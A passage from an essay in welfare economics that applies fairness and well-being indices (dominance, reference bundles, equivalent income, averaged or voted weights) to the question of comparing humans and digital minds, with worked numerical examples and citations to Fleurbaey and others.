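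If everyone has the same preferences, this principle is compatible with the Pareto principle, which here means that a distribution is better if everyone prefers their own bundle in it. The two principles conflict if even two people's preferences differ. Fleurbaey lists Gibbard's 1979 paper as the earliest of several works to find such a conflict.

The two minds' formulas provide an example with four distributions.

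| Distribution | Human's bundle | Digital mind's bundle | Value to the human | Value to the digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (7, 1) | (10, 8) | 64 | 82 |
| Q | (8, 4) | (9, 5) | 76 | 54 |
| R | (8, 10) | (1, 7) | 82 | 64 |
| S | (5, 9) | (4, 8) | 54 | 76 |

In P, the digital mind has more of both goods. If it gives the human one unit of space and three of compute, the result is Q, where the digital mind still has more of both. By the transfer principle, Q is at least as good as P. Both minds prefer R to Q, so R is better. In R, the human has more of both goods. If the human gives the digital mind three units of space and one of compute, the result is S, which is at least as good as R by the same principle. But both minds prefer P to S, so a government that followed the transfer principle and respected shared preferences could cycle through these four distributions forever, judging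 that no change made things worse.

Fleurbaey and Trannoy point out that the circle remains even if we give either principle priority and use the other only when the first doesn't apply. The table shows why. In both transfers one mind gains and the other loses, so the Pareto principle doesn't apply to them. The other two changes alter the total supply of goods, so they can't be transfers.

With only two minds, the circle depends on the total supply changing. P and Q contain 17 units of space and 9 of compute, while R and S contain 9 and 17. Fleurbaey and Trannoy prove that two people can't produce such a circle if the total supply is fixed, but that three or more can. A society of humans and digital minds would have far more than two members, so fixing the supply wouldn't rule out a circle.

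Fleurbaey and Trannoy also consider a rule that depends only on which bundles people hold, not on who holds which. Swapping the human's (8, 1) with the digital mind's (1, 8) would make no difference under this rule, though the value of each mind's bundle to that mind would fall from 73 to 17. The rule therefore conflicts with the Pareto principle even with a fixed supply and only two minds.

### Giving up one of the principles

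Anyone who wants to keep dominance everywhere could give up the own-preference principle. Fleurbaey and Trannoy think comparisons based only on bundles are still useful when we have no reliable information about preferences, as with postgraduate education in countries that have no market for it, or when it would be wrong to use that information. An example of the second case is the black market for kidneys in some developing countries. It provides evidence of how much poor people would accept for a kidney and how much rich people would pay, but we might reasonably refuse to use that evidence to judge anyone's welfare.

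Both reasons could apply to digital minds. We might not know what a digital mind prefers, or its owner might have designed it to want very little. But these are reasons to doubt particular preferences, and giving up the principle also means ignoring preferences that nobody doubts. Tungodden and Vallentyne add that the principle requires us to know only the order in which someone ranks bundles, which we can often, though not infallibly, infer from their choices. A weaker principle would probably not help either. Fleurbaey and Trannoy conjecture that the conflict will return whenever preferences affect, even slightly, how we compare bundles that don't dominate each other.

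Fleurbaey prefers to keep the own-preference principle and restrict dominance. He shows that an index that respects all possible preferences can apply dominance only within a "thin" set of bundles, in which any two can be ranked by size alone. One such set contains all bundles with equal amounts of space and compute, such as (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5). Every mind that wants more of both goods ranks these bundles in the same order, so differences in preference cannot create a circle. An index can keep dominance along one such line, but somebody has to choose the line, and the choice can favour one kind of mind. If the equal-amounts line is chosen, dominance also no longer ranks the human with (2, 9) against the digital mind with (1, 8), since neither bundle is on it.

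Another option is to apply dominance only when one mind has a large enough lead in every good. In the two-mind example, dominance is compatible with the own-preference principle if the required lead is at least nine times as much of each good. Scoring each mind's bundle by that mind's own formula shows why. A human with nine times a digital mind's holdings of *s* and *c* scores 81*s* + 9*c*, which is more than the digital mind's *s* + 9*c*, and the reverse case works in the same way. There is no reason to think this scoring is a fair index, since the scale of each formula is arbitrary, but it shows that a consistent ranking exists. However, the rule would rank very few pairs. It wouldn't even rank the magnate with (20, 20) above the digital mind with (1, 8), because the magnate has only two and a half times as much compute. The required lead also grows as minds become less alike.

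### Leaving some pairs unranked

An incomplete ranking doesn't automatically avoid the circle, since every step of the circle is a comparison that one of the two principles requires. To avoid it, the ranking has to leave out some comparisons that dominance requires. The most cautious version compares two minds only if they have the same preferences. It would compare humans who are alike enough with each other, and similar digital minds with each other, but never a human with a digital mind.

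Tungodden and Vallentyne suggest a way to extend such a ranking to people whose preferences differ but have the same structure, with different goods in corresponding roles. In their example, one person would trade two apples for an orange, and another would trade two oranges for an apple. Tungodden and Vallentyne count the two people as equal if the first has two apples and one orange and the second has one apple and two oranges.

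The two-mind example has this structure, because space matters to the human exactly as compute matters to the digital mind. The human's (8, 1) therefore corresponds to the digital mind's (1, 8), and the two minds have equal shares. The human is worse off with (2, 9) than with (8, 1), and so also worse off than the digital mind with (1, 8). This reverses step 1 of the circle, and the same reasoning reverses step 3. The method respects each mind's preferences, treats the two minds alike and gives a consistent ranking.

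It gives a stranger result for the robot that values space and compute equally. Tungodden and Vallentyne allow a change of units before the goods exchange roles, so that their comparisons don't depend on how we measure each good. If we measure space in units a third as large, the robot's preferences match the human's with the two goods swapped. The human's (8, 1) then corresponds to the robot having a third of an original unit of space and 24 units of compute. The robot would need more than 24 units in total to match a human with nine, and it isn't clear why more balanced preferences should entitle it to so much more.

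Such matches are easy to find here because the trade-off rates are constant. Tungodden and Vallentyne accept that relatively few real people may have preferences with the same structure, and that the method doesn't compare the rest. They call this a problem of radical incompleteness. Leaving a ranking incomplete is honest when we can't make the comparison, but if the ranking leaves out the comparison between the poorest humans and the poorest digital minds, the difference principle needs some other basis.

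### Comparing sets of options

Perhaps we should compare the options minds can choose from, not what they end up with. Fleurbaey mentions the view, which Kaushik Basu attributed to the Chicago school of economics, that two people with the same options are equally well off regardless of their preferences. This seems less paternalistic than comparing bundles, because each person can pick what suits them best.

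One set of options dominates another if, for every bundle in the second, the first contains a bundle with more of every good. Fleurbaey proved that this dominance conflicts with preferences in the same way. Suppose a space catalogue offers (8, 1) or (6, 2), and a compute catalogue offers (1, 8) or (2, 6). The best choice from the space catalogue is worth 73 to the human and 24 to the digital mind, and these values are reversed for the compute catalogue. Now add one unit of both goods to every bundle. The human's best choice from the enlarged compute catalogue is worth 34 to the human, and the digital mind's best choice from the enlarged space catalogue is also worth 34 to the digital mind. The four steps of the original circle then work with catalogues in place of bundles.

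Fleurbaey grants that giving someone a badly composed set of options may be less bad than giving them a bad bundle, because the person still has some choice. But it would be better if the options reflected what the person wanted. He therefore thinks dominance should apply only to a thin collection of sets, as with bundles.

If everyone in a single market faces the same prices, a mind with more money can buy more of everything than a mind with less, and no two minds disagree about which budget they would rather have. Ranking the larger budget higher therefore doesn't conflict with anyone's preferences, so comparing budgets is the most useful form of the proposal. But the comparison still depends on market prices, which depend on who has money to spend.

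### Goods that one mind has no use for

So far, both minds have wanted more of both goods, but a digital mind has no use for food. Sen's form of dominance, which ranks one bundle above another if it has more of some good and no less of any, then conflicts with preferences even for a single mind. If a digital mind receives an extra meal and nothing else, Sen's rule implies that it is better off, although it is indifferent to the meal.

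Requiring more of *every* good avoids this mistake, but someone can still come out ahead almost entirely through things they can't use. A digital mind with a warehouse full of food and slightly more compute than a hungry human has more of both goods. Tungodden and Vallentyne give a similar example in which one person has 100 oranges and 1 apple but cares almost only about apples, and another has 99 oranges and no apples but cares almost only about oranges. Dominance ranks the first person higher. They find this implausible, without needing to find a circle, because the first person has very little of what they care about and the second has plenty.

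Requiring a larger lead no longer prevents the conflict when one mind has no use for a good. Suppose a human values bundles of food and compute at 9 × food + compute, a digital mind values only compute, and one mind counts as better off than another if it has at least a hundred times as much of each good. A human with the bundle (100 food, 1,000 compute) is then better off than a digital mind with (1, 10). The digital mind prefers (1, 10) to (30,000, 5) because it a has more compute. With (30,000, 5), it is better off than a human with (300, 0.05), since it has a hundred times as much of both goods. But the human prefers (300, 0.05) to (100, 1,000), by about 2,700 to 1,900, so the ranking is again circular. A similar example exists for any multiple, because no amount of food makes up for a digital mind's loss of compute.

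We could compare two minds only by the goods both can use. We would then compare a human and a digital mind by space and compute alone, so a starving human with slightly more of both would count as better off than a well-supplied digital mind. Including food only for the human would avoid this, but "more of every good" has no clear meaning when the two lists of goods differ.

Matching goods by their roles is also harder in this case. If a human can use food, space and compute but a digital mind can use only space and compute, no exchange of roles gives their preferences the same structure. Treating electricity as the digital mind's counterpart to food does not solve this, because humans use electricity too.

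## Measuring each mind against a reference bundle

Another way to compare a human with a digital mind is to ask each how its bundle compares with the same fixed mix of goods, which economists call a reference bundle. Pazner and Schmeidler (1978) used one to define fair division in *Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations*. The resulting index relies on each mind's own trade-off rates, but it can rank minds whose rates are very different.

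### How the method works

1. Choose a reference bundle, such as (1, 1).
2. For each mind, find the multiple of the reference bundle that it would consider exactly as good as what it has.
3. Rank the mind with the higher multiple as better off.

A mind with preferences *u* and bundle *a* gets the score *λ* that solves *u*(*a*) = *u*(*λx*₀), where *x*₀ is the reference bundle. The human values its own bundle, (8, 1), at 73 and (1, 1) at 10, so it would be indifferent between its own bundle and (7.3, 7.3). The digital mind would be indifferent between its own bundle, (1, 8), and (7.3, 7.3), so both score 7.3. Pazner and Schmeidler call such a distribution egalitarian-equivalent, because everyone finds what they have as good as one common bundle. The two minds couldn't both have (7.3, 7.3), since together they hold only 9 units of each good. An equal split would give them (4.5, 4.5) each, which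 both would like much less than what they have.

Each score depends only on which bundles a mind finds equally good, so the method doesn't compare the two minds' welfare. For example, multiplying the digital mind's formula by ten multiplies the values of both its bundle and (1, 1) by ten, so its score is still 7.3.

The index also passes the own-preference test, since a mind needs a larger multiple of the reference bundle to match a bundle it prefers. Replacing either mind's bundle with (5, 5) lowers that mind's score from 7.3 to 5. Giving the digital mind (2, 6), which seemed to help it under the legislators' weights, lowers its score to 5.6. A badly chosen reference bundle could lead a government to help the wrong mind, but a mind's score can't rise when it gets something it likes less.

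Like any index that respects differing preferences, this one violates dominance. With the reference bundle (1, 1), a human with (2, 9) scores 2.7 and ranks below the digital mind with (1, 8), despite having more of both goods. Fleurbaey (2008) reports in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach* that, under mild conditions, a ranking that respects preferences and keeps dominance along some line of bundles, straight or curved, must be of the reference-bundle type.

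### Three conditions that make everyone equal

Fleurbaey shows where this index fits among the alternatives by considering three conditions:

1. Respect for preferences: a mind is equally well off with any two bundles that it likes equally.
2. Order only: the index uses the order in which a mind ranks bundles, not the size of its utility numbers.
3. Independence: a comparison of two minds uses only their utilities for the bundles they hold, not their preferences over other bundles.

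An index that meets all three must rank everyone as equally well off, as long as nobody's bundle is empty. To see why, suppose a human with bundle A and a digital mind with bundle B both have a utility of 73. Imagine a third mind that assigns 73 to both B and some bundle C, and suppose the human also assigns 73 to C.

1. The human is as well off with A as with C, by respect for preferences.
2. The human with C is as well off as the third mind with C, by independence, since both have a utility of 73 for it.
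3. The third mind is as well off with C as with B, by respect for preferences.
4. The third mind with B is as well off as the digital mind with B, by independence.

So the human with A and the digital mind with B are equally well off. But the order-only condition lets us rescale either mind's utilities, so we can make the two utilities equal for any pair of bundles. Even the same human with (8, 1) and with (800, 100) would then have to count as equally well off. If we strengthen the first condition so that a mind is always better off with a bundle it prefers, no index meets all three conditions.

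Dropping any one of the conditions allows a different kind of index.

| Condition dropped | Resulting index | How it could compare the two minds |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for preferences | Perfectionist | Add up the units of space and compute |
| Order only | Welfarist | Compare how satisfied each mind is |
| Independence | Reference-bundle | Compare multiples of (1, 1) |

Arneson's dilemma between perfectionism and welfarism therefore leaves out a third option, which has the properties Roemer asked for. Fleurbaey grants that the dilemma is real for anyone who insists on independence. Under that condition, an index that fully respects preferences has to be welfarist, and an index that uses only the order of preferences has to be perfectionist.

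The reference-bundle index breaks independence because the human's score for (8, 1) depends on what it thinks of (7.3, 7.3), a bundle nobody has. It seems reasonable to consider such bundles. Suppose the supply is (9, 9), the human has (4.6, 1) and the digital mind has (4.4, 8). Neither bundle dominates the other. The human prefers an equal share of the supply to its own bundle, by 45 to 42.4, while the digital mind prefers its own bundle to an equal share, by 76.4 to 45. If both have a right to an equal share, as the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus assumed in 1948, only the human has a complaint. An index that obeys independence can't take that complaint into account.

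Welfarists object that the index leaves out how minds feel. If two minds have the same preferences and the same bundle, they get the same score, even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey answers that levels of satisfaction can contradict people's own views about who is better off. Two people may both prefer the first one's life, even though the first is less satisfied because her life used to be even better. He would count moods as one of the things people have preferences about. This answer is weaker for a digital mind designed not to care about its own misery, since that misery would not affect its score.

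### The reference bundle decides the ranking

Changing the reference bundle can reverse the ranking of the two minds.

| Reference bundle | The human with (8, 1) | The digital mind with (1, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| (9, 1) | 0.89 | 4.06 |
| (1, 9) | 4.06 | 0.89 |

With weights, the human had the larger share if space had the greater weight, but with a reference bundle, the human ranks higher if the bundle contains less space than compute. The human places a high value on a bundle that is mostly space, so a small multiple of it is as good to the human as (8, 1), and the human's score is low. Fleurbaey states the general rule that raising the amount of a good in the reference lowers the rank of those who are especially keen on it.

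If society gives priority to whoever scores lowest, each kind of mind therefore benefits from a reference rich in the goods it wants. A poverty line based on the human body, which would favour humans, fails the source test, as does a list of what a server needs, which would favour digital minds.

The tie with (1, 1) isn't evidence of neutrality either. If we halve the unit of compute, "one unit of each" contains half as much compute as before, and the scores become 7.7 for the human and 13.3 for the digital mind. The index passes the unit test only if the reference is a fixed physical mix, such as ten square metres and one petaFLOP/s, which we convert when the units change.

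Some lopsided references also give results that are hard to believe. With the reference (9, 1), a human magnate with 20 units of each good scores 2.44, below the digital mind with (1, 8). To rank the magnate higher, the reference can have at most about 3.8 times as much space as compute. Likewise, a digital magnate with (20, 20) ranks above the human with (8, 1) only if the reference has at most about 3.8 times as much compute as space. Anyone confident that both magnates are better off can rule out references outside this range, but the original two minds could still come out in either order within it.

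We could give each kind its own reference, (9, 1) for humans and (1, 9) for digital minds, and both would score 0.89. But we would have to decide that these two bundles are equivalent. Doubling the human's reference to (18, 2) would halve the human's score, and we can't work out which size is right from either mind's preferences. *Interpersonal Comparisons by Means of Money Metric Utilities* (Capéau, Decoster and De Sadeleer, 2019) argues for using the same reference prices for everyone when the reference consists of prices.

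### The average share as a reference

The average share of the total supply is a natural candidate for the reference bundle, because its definition doesn't depend on either mind's preferences. It also passes the unit test, since the supply is a physical quantity. In the two-mind example, the supply is (9, 9), so the average share has the same proportions as (1, 1) and the minds tie.

Now suppose a new data centre raises the supply to (9, 90), but neither mind receives any of the extra compute. Measured in multiples of (1, 10), the human scores 3.84 and the digital mind 0.80. The digital mind now ranks far below the human, although their bundles and preferences have not changed.

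This change is less arbitrary than it looks. The average share is now (4.5, 45), which both minds would prefer to what they have. It would take the human from 73 to 85.5 and the digital mind from 73 to 409.5. If every mind has a right to an average share, the digital mind has lost far more by not getting one. But this argument depends on that right existing, and whoever built the data centre may have a better claim to the compute than either mind.

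The reference (1, 10) is also outside the range that the two magnates suggested. In a larger society with the same proportions of space and compute, a digital mind with (20, 20) would score 2.2 and rank below the human with (8, 1). This is a reason to doubt that the average share always measures who is better off, even if it shows who has received less than their due.

Copying has less effect on this reference than on averaged weights. If digital minds copy themselves without adding to the supply, the average share shrinks but keeps its proportions, so the ranking of any two existing minds stays the same unless their bundles change. If every copy brings its own hardware, the proportions shift. With one human holding (8, 1) and nine digital minds holding (1, 8), the average share is (1.7, 7.3). The human then scores 3.23 and each digital mind 1.08, so copying would make the digital minds the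 worst-off group, whereas under averaged weights it put the human last.

### Equivalent income

A reference can also be a set of prices. A mind's equivalent income is the amount of money that would make it as well off at the reference prices as it is now. For each of the two minds, this is what the cheapest bundle with a value of 73 by that mind's own formula costs at those prices.

| Reference prices (space, compute) | The human's equivalent income | The digital mind's equivalent income |
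|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| (1, 4) | 8.1 | 32.4 |
| (4, 1) | 32.4 | 8.1 |

When compute is expensive, the digital mind looks rich because it would need a lot of money to replace the compute it has.

Fleurbaey would normally set reference prices close to actual ones, or near the middle of the range if actual prices vary widely. But he allows an exception when the market favours one way of life. In his example, meat is a cheaper source of protein than vegetables. Reference prices that made the two diets equally expensive would lower the equivalent incomes of committed vegetarians, so they would count as worse off than meat eaters with the same income. Humans might be in the vegetarians' position if a human body costs far more to maintain than a digital mind. Reference prices that made human upkeep cheaper would lower humans' equivalent incomes and strengthen their claim to help.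 But this difference in cost may not be unfair in the way Fleurbaey has in mind, since it comes from biology rather than the market.

Equivalent income can also include things people don't buy. Suppose Arrow's haemophiliac has an income of $20,000 and would give up $4,000 of it to be healthy. With good health as the reference, his equivalent income is $16,000, so he counts as worse off than a healthy neighbour with $20,000. Fleurbaey suggests choosing references at which we would be content to compare people by income alone. Good health qualifies because we compare healthy people's incomes without first asking how much they enjoy their health. *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income* (2026) reports that researchers typically set the non-monetary references at the best or "ideal" outcomes. But there may be no ideal amount of compute, since a digital mind can keep gaining from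 more until it reaches the limits of the technology.

We also can't just add up equivalent incomes. Fleurbaey describes an example by the economists Blackorby and Donaldson in which two people with the same preferences each have one unit of two goods. Both value a bundle at the amount of the first good or the amount of the second plus one, whichever is smaller. At reference prices of 1 each, both have an equivalent income of 1. If one gives the other a tenth of a unit of the first good, their equivalent incomes become 0.9 and 1.2. The total rises from 2 to 2.1, so a government that maximised it would make two equal people unequal. Fleurbaey reports that avoiding this requires giving absolute priority to the worse-off of two people with the same preferences, which is close to Rawls's difference principle.

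### A reference that contains food

Suppose the human values bundles at 9 × food + 9 × space + compute and has 4 units of food, 8 of space and 1 of compute, for a total value of 109. The digital mind has 1 unit of space and 8 of compute, and has no use for food. Every reference bundle in the table contains one unit each of space and compute.

| Food in the reference bundle | The human's score | The digital mind's score |
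|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 7.3 |

The digital mind loses nothing by having no food, which is an advantage over the geometric mean, which is zero when any good is missing. But whoever chooses the amount of food in the reference bundle can put the human above or below the digital mind, with a tie at about 0.55 units. A reference bundle of food alone wouldn't work, because no amount of food would be as good for the digital mind as its compute.

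Including a good is harder to justify when nobody can have it. In 1950 Arrow imagined a fair distribution in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, and asked whether the wine-lovers should get extra bread if all the wine is destroyed. He thought not, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration." *Do Irrelevant Commodities Matter?* (Fleurbaey and Tadenuma, 2005) turns this into the condition that when a good is missing from two distributions, preferences over that good shouldn't affect which distribution is better.

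A reference bundle that includes food can break this condition. Suppose "food" means fresh fruit, which the human can live without, and none is available. With one unit of each good in the reference, the human with (8, 1) scores 3.84. If the human liked fruit twice as much, the score would fall to 2.61. The human would then have a stronger claim to space and compute merely because of missing fruit more.

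We could drop fruit from the reference whenever there is none, but the rankings with and without fruit have to be consistent. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma show how difficult this is with two people, Robinson and Friday. Suppose we judge that 8 units of bread for Robinson and 5 for Friday is better than 10 and 1. Both might prefer wine to the same amount of bread when they get 8 and 5 units, but prefer bread when they get 10 and 1. Since a distribution is better if everyone prefers it, 8 and 5 must then be better than 10 and 1 for wine too. But preferences over bread are irrelevant when there is only wine, so this ranking has to hold whatever the two think of bread.

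Under other possible preferences, the same judgement about bread would lead to more extreme conclusions, such as that giving Robinson 1 unit of wine and Friday 5.1 is better than giving Robinson 100 and Friday 5. Friday therefore becomes a dictator, whose slightest gain outweighs any loss to Robinson. The result extends to distributions of both goods if there are some goods that everybody could do without, given enough of the others.

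Fleurbaey and Tadenuma find that one individual need not decide every comparison if every good is indispensable to at least one person, and their example of a fairer rule uses a reference bundle. A society of humans and digital minds might meet this condition more easily than a society of humans alone, since humans can't do without food and digital minds can't do without compute. But if the rule must work for all possible preferences, one individual still decides every comparison between distributions that lack some good.

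A stricter condition would also ignore each mind's preferences over goods that it doesn't consume. A fair rule is then possible only if at least one mind needs every good. A mixed society might have no such mind, because humans can survive without compute and digital minds without food. Fleurbaey and Tadenuma consider this condition less compelling, since it would prevent us from noticing that two people would both gain by swapping what they have. Their theorems assume that everyone wants more of every good, which isn't true of digital minds and food. Without this assumption, a rule can technically avoid dictatorship, but in their example it does so by letting one person decide some comparisons and another person decide others.

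The published version, Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2007), suggests that the difficulties are less serious for broad categories of goods, or for what people are able to do and be. People can live well without singing or without hiking, for instance, but perhaps not without any recreation. The 2005 version adds that humans are similar enough for us to measure and compare achievements such as literacy and nutrition. Humans and digital minds may not be similar enough for such comparisons.

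### Can fairness settle the reference?

Fleurbaey accepts that rankings depend on the reference when preferences differ in certain ways. He argues that the rankings are still not arbitrary, because a principle of fairness can justify a particular reference. One of his examples is a result by the economists Maniquet and Sprumont about people who share a public good, such as a park. Some contribute money and others receive a subsidy. If reducing one person's contribution and another's subsidy by the same amount is always an improvement, the right measure of each person's situation is the size of park that would be as good for them as their actual situation if they neither paid nor received anything.

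Similar arguments support the general method. *On the measurement of well-being with reference consumption* (Maniquet and Moramarco, 2022) shows that if only the reference bundle matters, Angus Deaton's distance function is the only measure that meets basic conditions. This function scales the reference until it is as good as what a person has. The paper's candidates for the reference include a poverty line, an index of needs and the average consumption of some group. *Fairness and well-being measurement* (Fleurbaey and Maniquet, 2017) uses principles of fairness to justify two families of measures, one resembling multiples of a reference bundle and the other resembling equivalent income. Both families still require choosing a reference.

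Fleurbaey convincingly answers the charge that any reference is as good as another. Anyone who proposes a reference has to give a reason for it, and others can debate whether that reason is fair. But he admits that the theory is far from covering every setting. The park example works because paying nothing is an obvious neutral point for everybody, and space and compute have no such point. The closest substitute is an equal share of the supply, but this is only partly neutral because the supply depends on past demand. An economy built for humans contains a lot of housing and little compute, so an equal share would resemble a human's ideal bundle, and humans would tend to rank low.

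There is little precedent for using this method across kinds of mind. Fleurbaey and Van der Linden (2021), in *Fair Social Ordering, Egalitarianism, and Animal Welfare*, include other species in a theory of fair distribution, but they treat animal welfare as a public good that humans consume, so the animals have no bundles of their own to compare with a reference.

Even a fair reference could produce misleading rankings when minds need very different amounts to have a life worth living. *Measuring Well-Being and Lives Worth Living* (Fleurbaey and Ponthiere, 2022) shows that equivalent income can rank someone whose life isn't worth living above someone whose life is, if the two have different standards. The same can happen with scores based on multiples of (1, 1). Suppose a human considers its life worth living at a score of 2 or more, and a digital mind at 8 or more. A human who scores 3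 then ranks below the digital mind with 7.3, although only the human's life meets its own standard. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere propose subtracting each individual's threshold from their equivalent income. Doing the same with the scores here would give the human 1 and the digital mind −0.7, which reverses the ranking.

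## Weights taken from the minds themselves

Someone has to choose a reference bundle, just as someone has to choose the weights in an ordinary index. A democratic solution is to take the weights from the minds whose shares the index compares, so that neither kind of mind simply imposes its own weights. The result depends on how we combine many opinions into one set of weights, and on who can add new opinions.

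Decancq and Lugo (2010), in *Weights in multidimensional indices of well-being*, sort the existing methods into three classes:

- Data-driven methods calculate weights from what people have, without asking what they value.
- Normative methods start from a judgement about what matters, such as the opinion of experts or a decision to weight all goods equally.
- Hybrid methods combine data on what people have with evidence of what they value, such as survey answers or reported satisfaction with life.

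Data-driven methods are open to the objection, based on David Hume's argument, that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. If digital minds hold most of the compute, that alone doesn't show how much compute should count. Normative methods avoid this objection, but they judge some people's lives by values those people don't share. Decancq and Lugo concede that hybrid methods may have both problems. They ultimately test any set of weights by whether it implies reasonable trade-off rates, but the human and the digital mind disagree about those rates.

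### Averaging stated weights

The most direct method is to ask each mind for its weights and average the answers. Decancq and Lugo describe a study in which 400 German experts divided a budget of points among indicators of air pollution. The results were very consistent, even though the experts came from different social backgrounds. Chowdhury and Squire asked development researchers around the world to weight the three components of the HDI, and the average didn't differ significantly from equal weights. But an average can hide disagreement. If a human gives space a weight of 0.9 and a digital mind gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which neither of them supports.

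The way we ask can also affect the answers. ODI's *Incorporating people's values in development* outlines six methods that derive weights from people's responses to hypothetical scenarios, and warns that the methods may give different results.

A simple average also fails the unit test. In the two-mind example, the average weights are equal and the minds tie. If we halve the unit of compute, the human wants 18 of the new units for a unit of space instead of nine, so the human's weight on space rises from 0.9 to 0.95. The digital mind's rises from 0.1 to 0.18. The average weight on space is now 0.56, and the digital mind leads 7.5 to 5.4, although neither mind has changed its preferences or its bundle.

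The geometric mean of the trade-off rates solves this problem. The human wants nine units of compute for a unit of space and the digital mind wants a ninth of a unit, so the mean is one unit. After the change of units, the mean is two of the new units, which is the same amount of compute. However, neither kind of average solves the problem of numbers.

### What copying does to the weights

Digital minds can shift averaged weights by copying themselves. The table shows how far copying can shift the weights under several methods, starting from one human and one digital mind.

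| Method | Weight on space with 1 digital mind | With 9 | With 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of stated weights | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.108 |
| Median of stated weights | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One vote for each kind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With 99 digital minds, the mean weights are close to those a digital mind would choose alone. The human's bundle then scores 1.8 and each digital mind's scores 7.2, so the human looks very poor. If society gives priority to whoever has least, the human would come first. But as with the legislators' weights, a government that followed the index would provide the wrong good, here compute instead of space.

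Some index makers use the median because extreme answers don't affect it. But with unlike minds, the larger group then sets the weights alone, so two digital minds are enough to outvote one human.

The prospect of help also gives minds a reason to misreport their weights. The human's bundle is mostly space, so they look poorer if space counts for little. If help comes as money, the human gains by claiming not to care about space, and the digital mind gains by claiming not to care about compute. Respondents to a survey that determines who gets help could therefore report the reverse of what they want.

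Giving each kind one vote restores the weight of 0.5 however many copies there are, but it requires a rule for counting kinds. If brain emulations and other digital minds count as two kinds with the same weights, the mean falls to 0.37. Humans could restore it to 0.5 by claiming that city dwellers and nomads are also two kinds. Voting by kind also disadvantages individuals in the larger group. With one human and 99 digital minds, each digital mind has a ninety-ninth of the human's influence, even if its interests are just as weighty.

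Shulman and Bostrom suggest a different rule, under which anyone who makes duplicates must share their own voting power with them. They argue that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would probably change the constitution so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most clones, and it may then be acceptable to apply the same rule to digital minds. This argument is fairly convincing for exact copies, because the rule treats humans and digital minds alike. If one digital mind makes 98 copies of itself, the 99 share one vote and the mean weight stays at 0.5.

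The rule doesn't cover a company that trains 99 separate digital minds with similar preferences. It also becomes less fair as copies change. A copy that has spent a thousand subjective years apart from the original may want quite different things, and would have a good case for its own vote. We would have to decide how different two minds must be to count separately, which is much like deciding what counts as a kind.

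### Asking what everyone needs

We could ask minds what everyone should have instead of what they want for themselves. In a study published in 1985, Mack and Lansley asked people in Britain which items all adults should be able to afford, and counted an item as a necessity if at least half chose it. The sociologist Björn Halleröd later weighted each item by the proportion of people who considered it necessary. According to Decancq and Lugo, a study of European countries found that weights based on such answers made little difference to how the countries ranked.

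If respondents thought only of themselves in a society with nine digital minds for every human, food would not be a necessity under Mack and Lansley's rule and would have a weight of 0.1 under Halleröd's method. But respondents may also consider what others need. Decancq and Lugo cite a Belgian study by Van den Bosch, which found that people could distinguish reasonably well between what they had themselves and what others needed. A digital mind could likewise recognise that humans need food, even though it doesn't eat.

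If digital minds answered in this spirit, they would presumably say that food is necessary for humans but not for digital minds. This is sensible, but it gives us two lists of necessities, and an index needs one set of weights. Two lists may be enough for some purposes. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that many countries pay disability benefits, and that few people consider this unfair to those who don't receive them. A state could similarly pay humans a higher basic income because they need more to survive. It could do this knowing only what each kind requires, without having to judge whether a well-housed human has more than a digital mind with plenty of compute.

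### Voting on weights

Decancq, Van Ootegem and Verhofstadt (2011), in *What if we voted on the weights of a multidimensional well-being index?*, simulated a vote using survey data from 1,552 people in Flanders, who had rated the importance of nine aspects of life, including health, education, income and personal relationships. The researchers measured support for each of nine sets of weights as the average proportion of pairs of aspects that it ranked in the same order as a respondent did.

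No set of weights had much support. The most popular set matched 40 percent of pairs, and equal weights came last with 24 percent. The choice also mattered for policy because it changed who counted as badly off. With a cutoff of 60 percent of the median score, 13.7 percent of the population were badly off under at least one set of weights, but only 1.2 percent were under all nine. Decancq and colleagues conclude that imposing common weights is seriously paternalistic even within this one population. They accept some paternalism because weights that vary between individuals conflict with dominance.

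The poor result for equal weights may be partly due to how agreement was counted. Equal weights treat every pair of aspects as a tie, so they match a respondent only on pairs the respondent rated exactly the same. Someone who thinks health is slightly more important than income counts as disagreeing completely on that pair.

In the two-mind example, there are only two goods and so only one pair to put in order. Any weights that favour space have the human's full support and none of the digital mind's, which averages 50 percent. Weights that favour compute also average 50 percent, with the support reversed. Equal weights have no support, so this compromise loses to weights that favour either good, and weights of 9 to 1 get the same support as weights of 1.1 to 1. If there are nine digital minds for every human, any weights that favour compute win with 90 percent. A voting rule that took account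 of how far weights are from what each mind wants would treat compromises better, but it would require a way to compare the size of one mind's disagreement with another's.

### Weights from statistics

Some methods set weights without using anyone's opinions. In 1988 Desai and Shah set each good's weight in a poverty index at the proportion of people who weren't deprived of it, on the theory that people mind a shortage more when few others share it. An advantage of this rule is that luxuries count for little, because few people have them.

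Suppose humans count as deprived of compute and digital minds as deprived of space. With nine digital minds for every human, the rule gives space a weight of 0.1 and compute a weight of 0.9, which are the digital minds' own weights. With 99, the weight on space falls to 0.01, lower than even the digital minds would choose. Food would be in the same position as caviar, because only humans have any. Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting weights in multidimensional indices of well-being and deprivation*, note that Osberg and Sharpe used frequencies in the opposite way in part of their index, giving less weight where fewer people are at risk. Here, that would give space a weight of 0.9 with nine digital minds and 0.99 with 99. We can't tell from these numbers alone which approach is right.

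A more elaborate method is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of several measurements that varies most across a population. It is useful when the measurements rise and fall together and we want to avoid counting the same thing twice. The components of the HDI, for example, have correlations of about 0.8.

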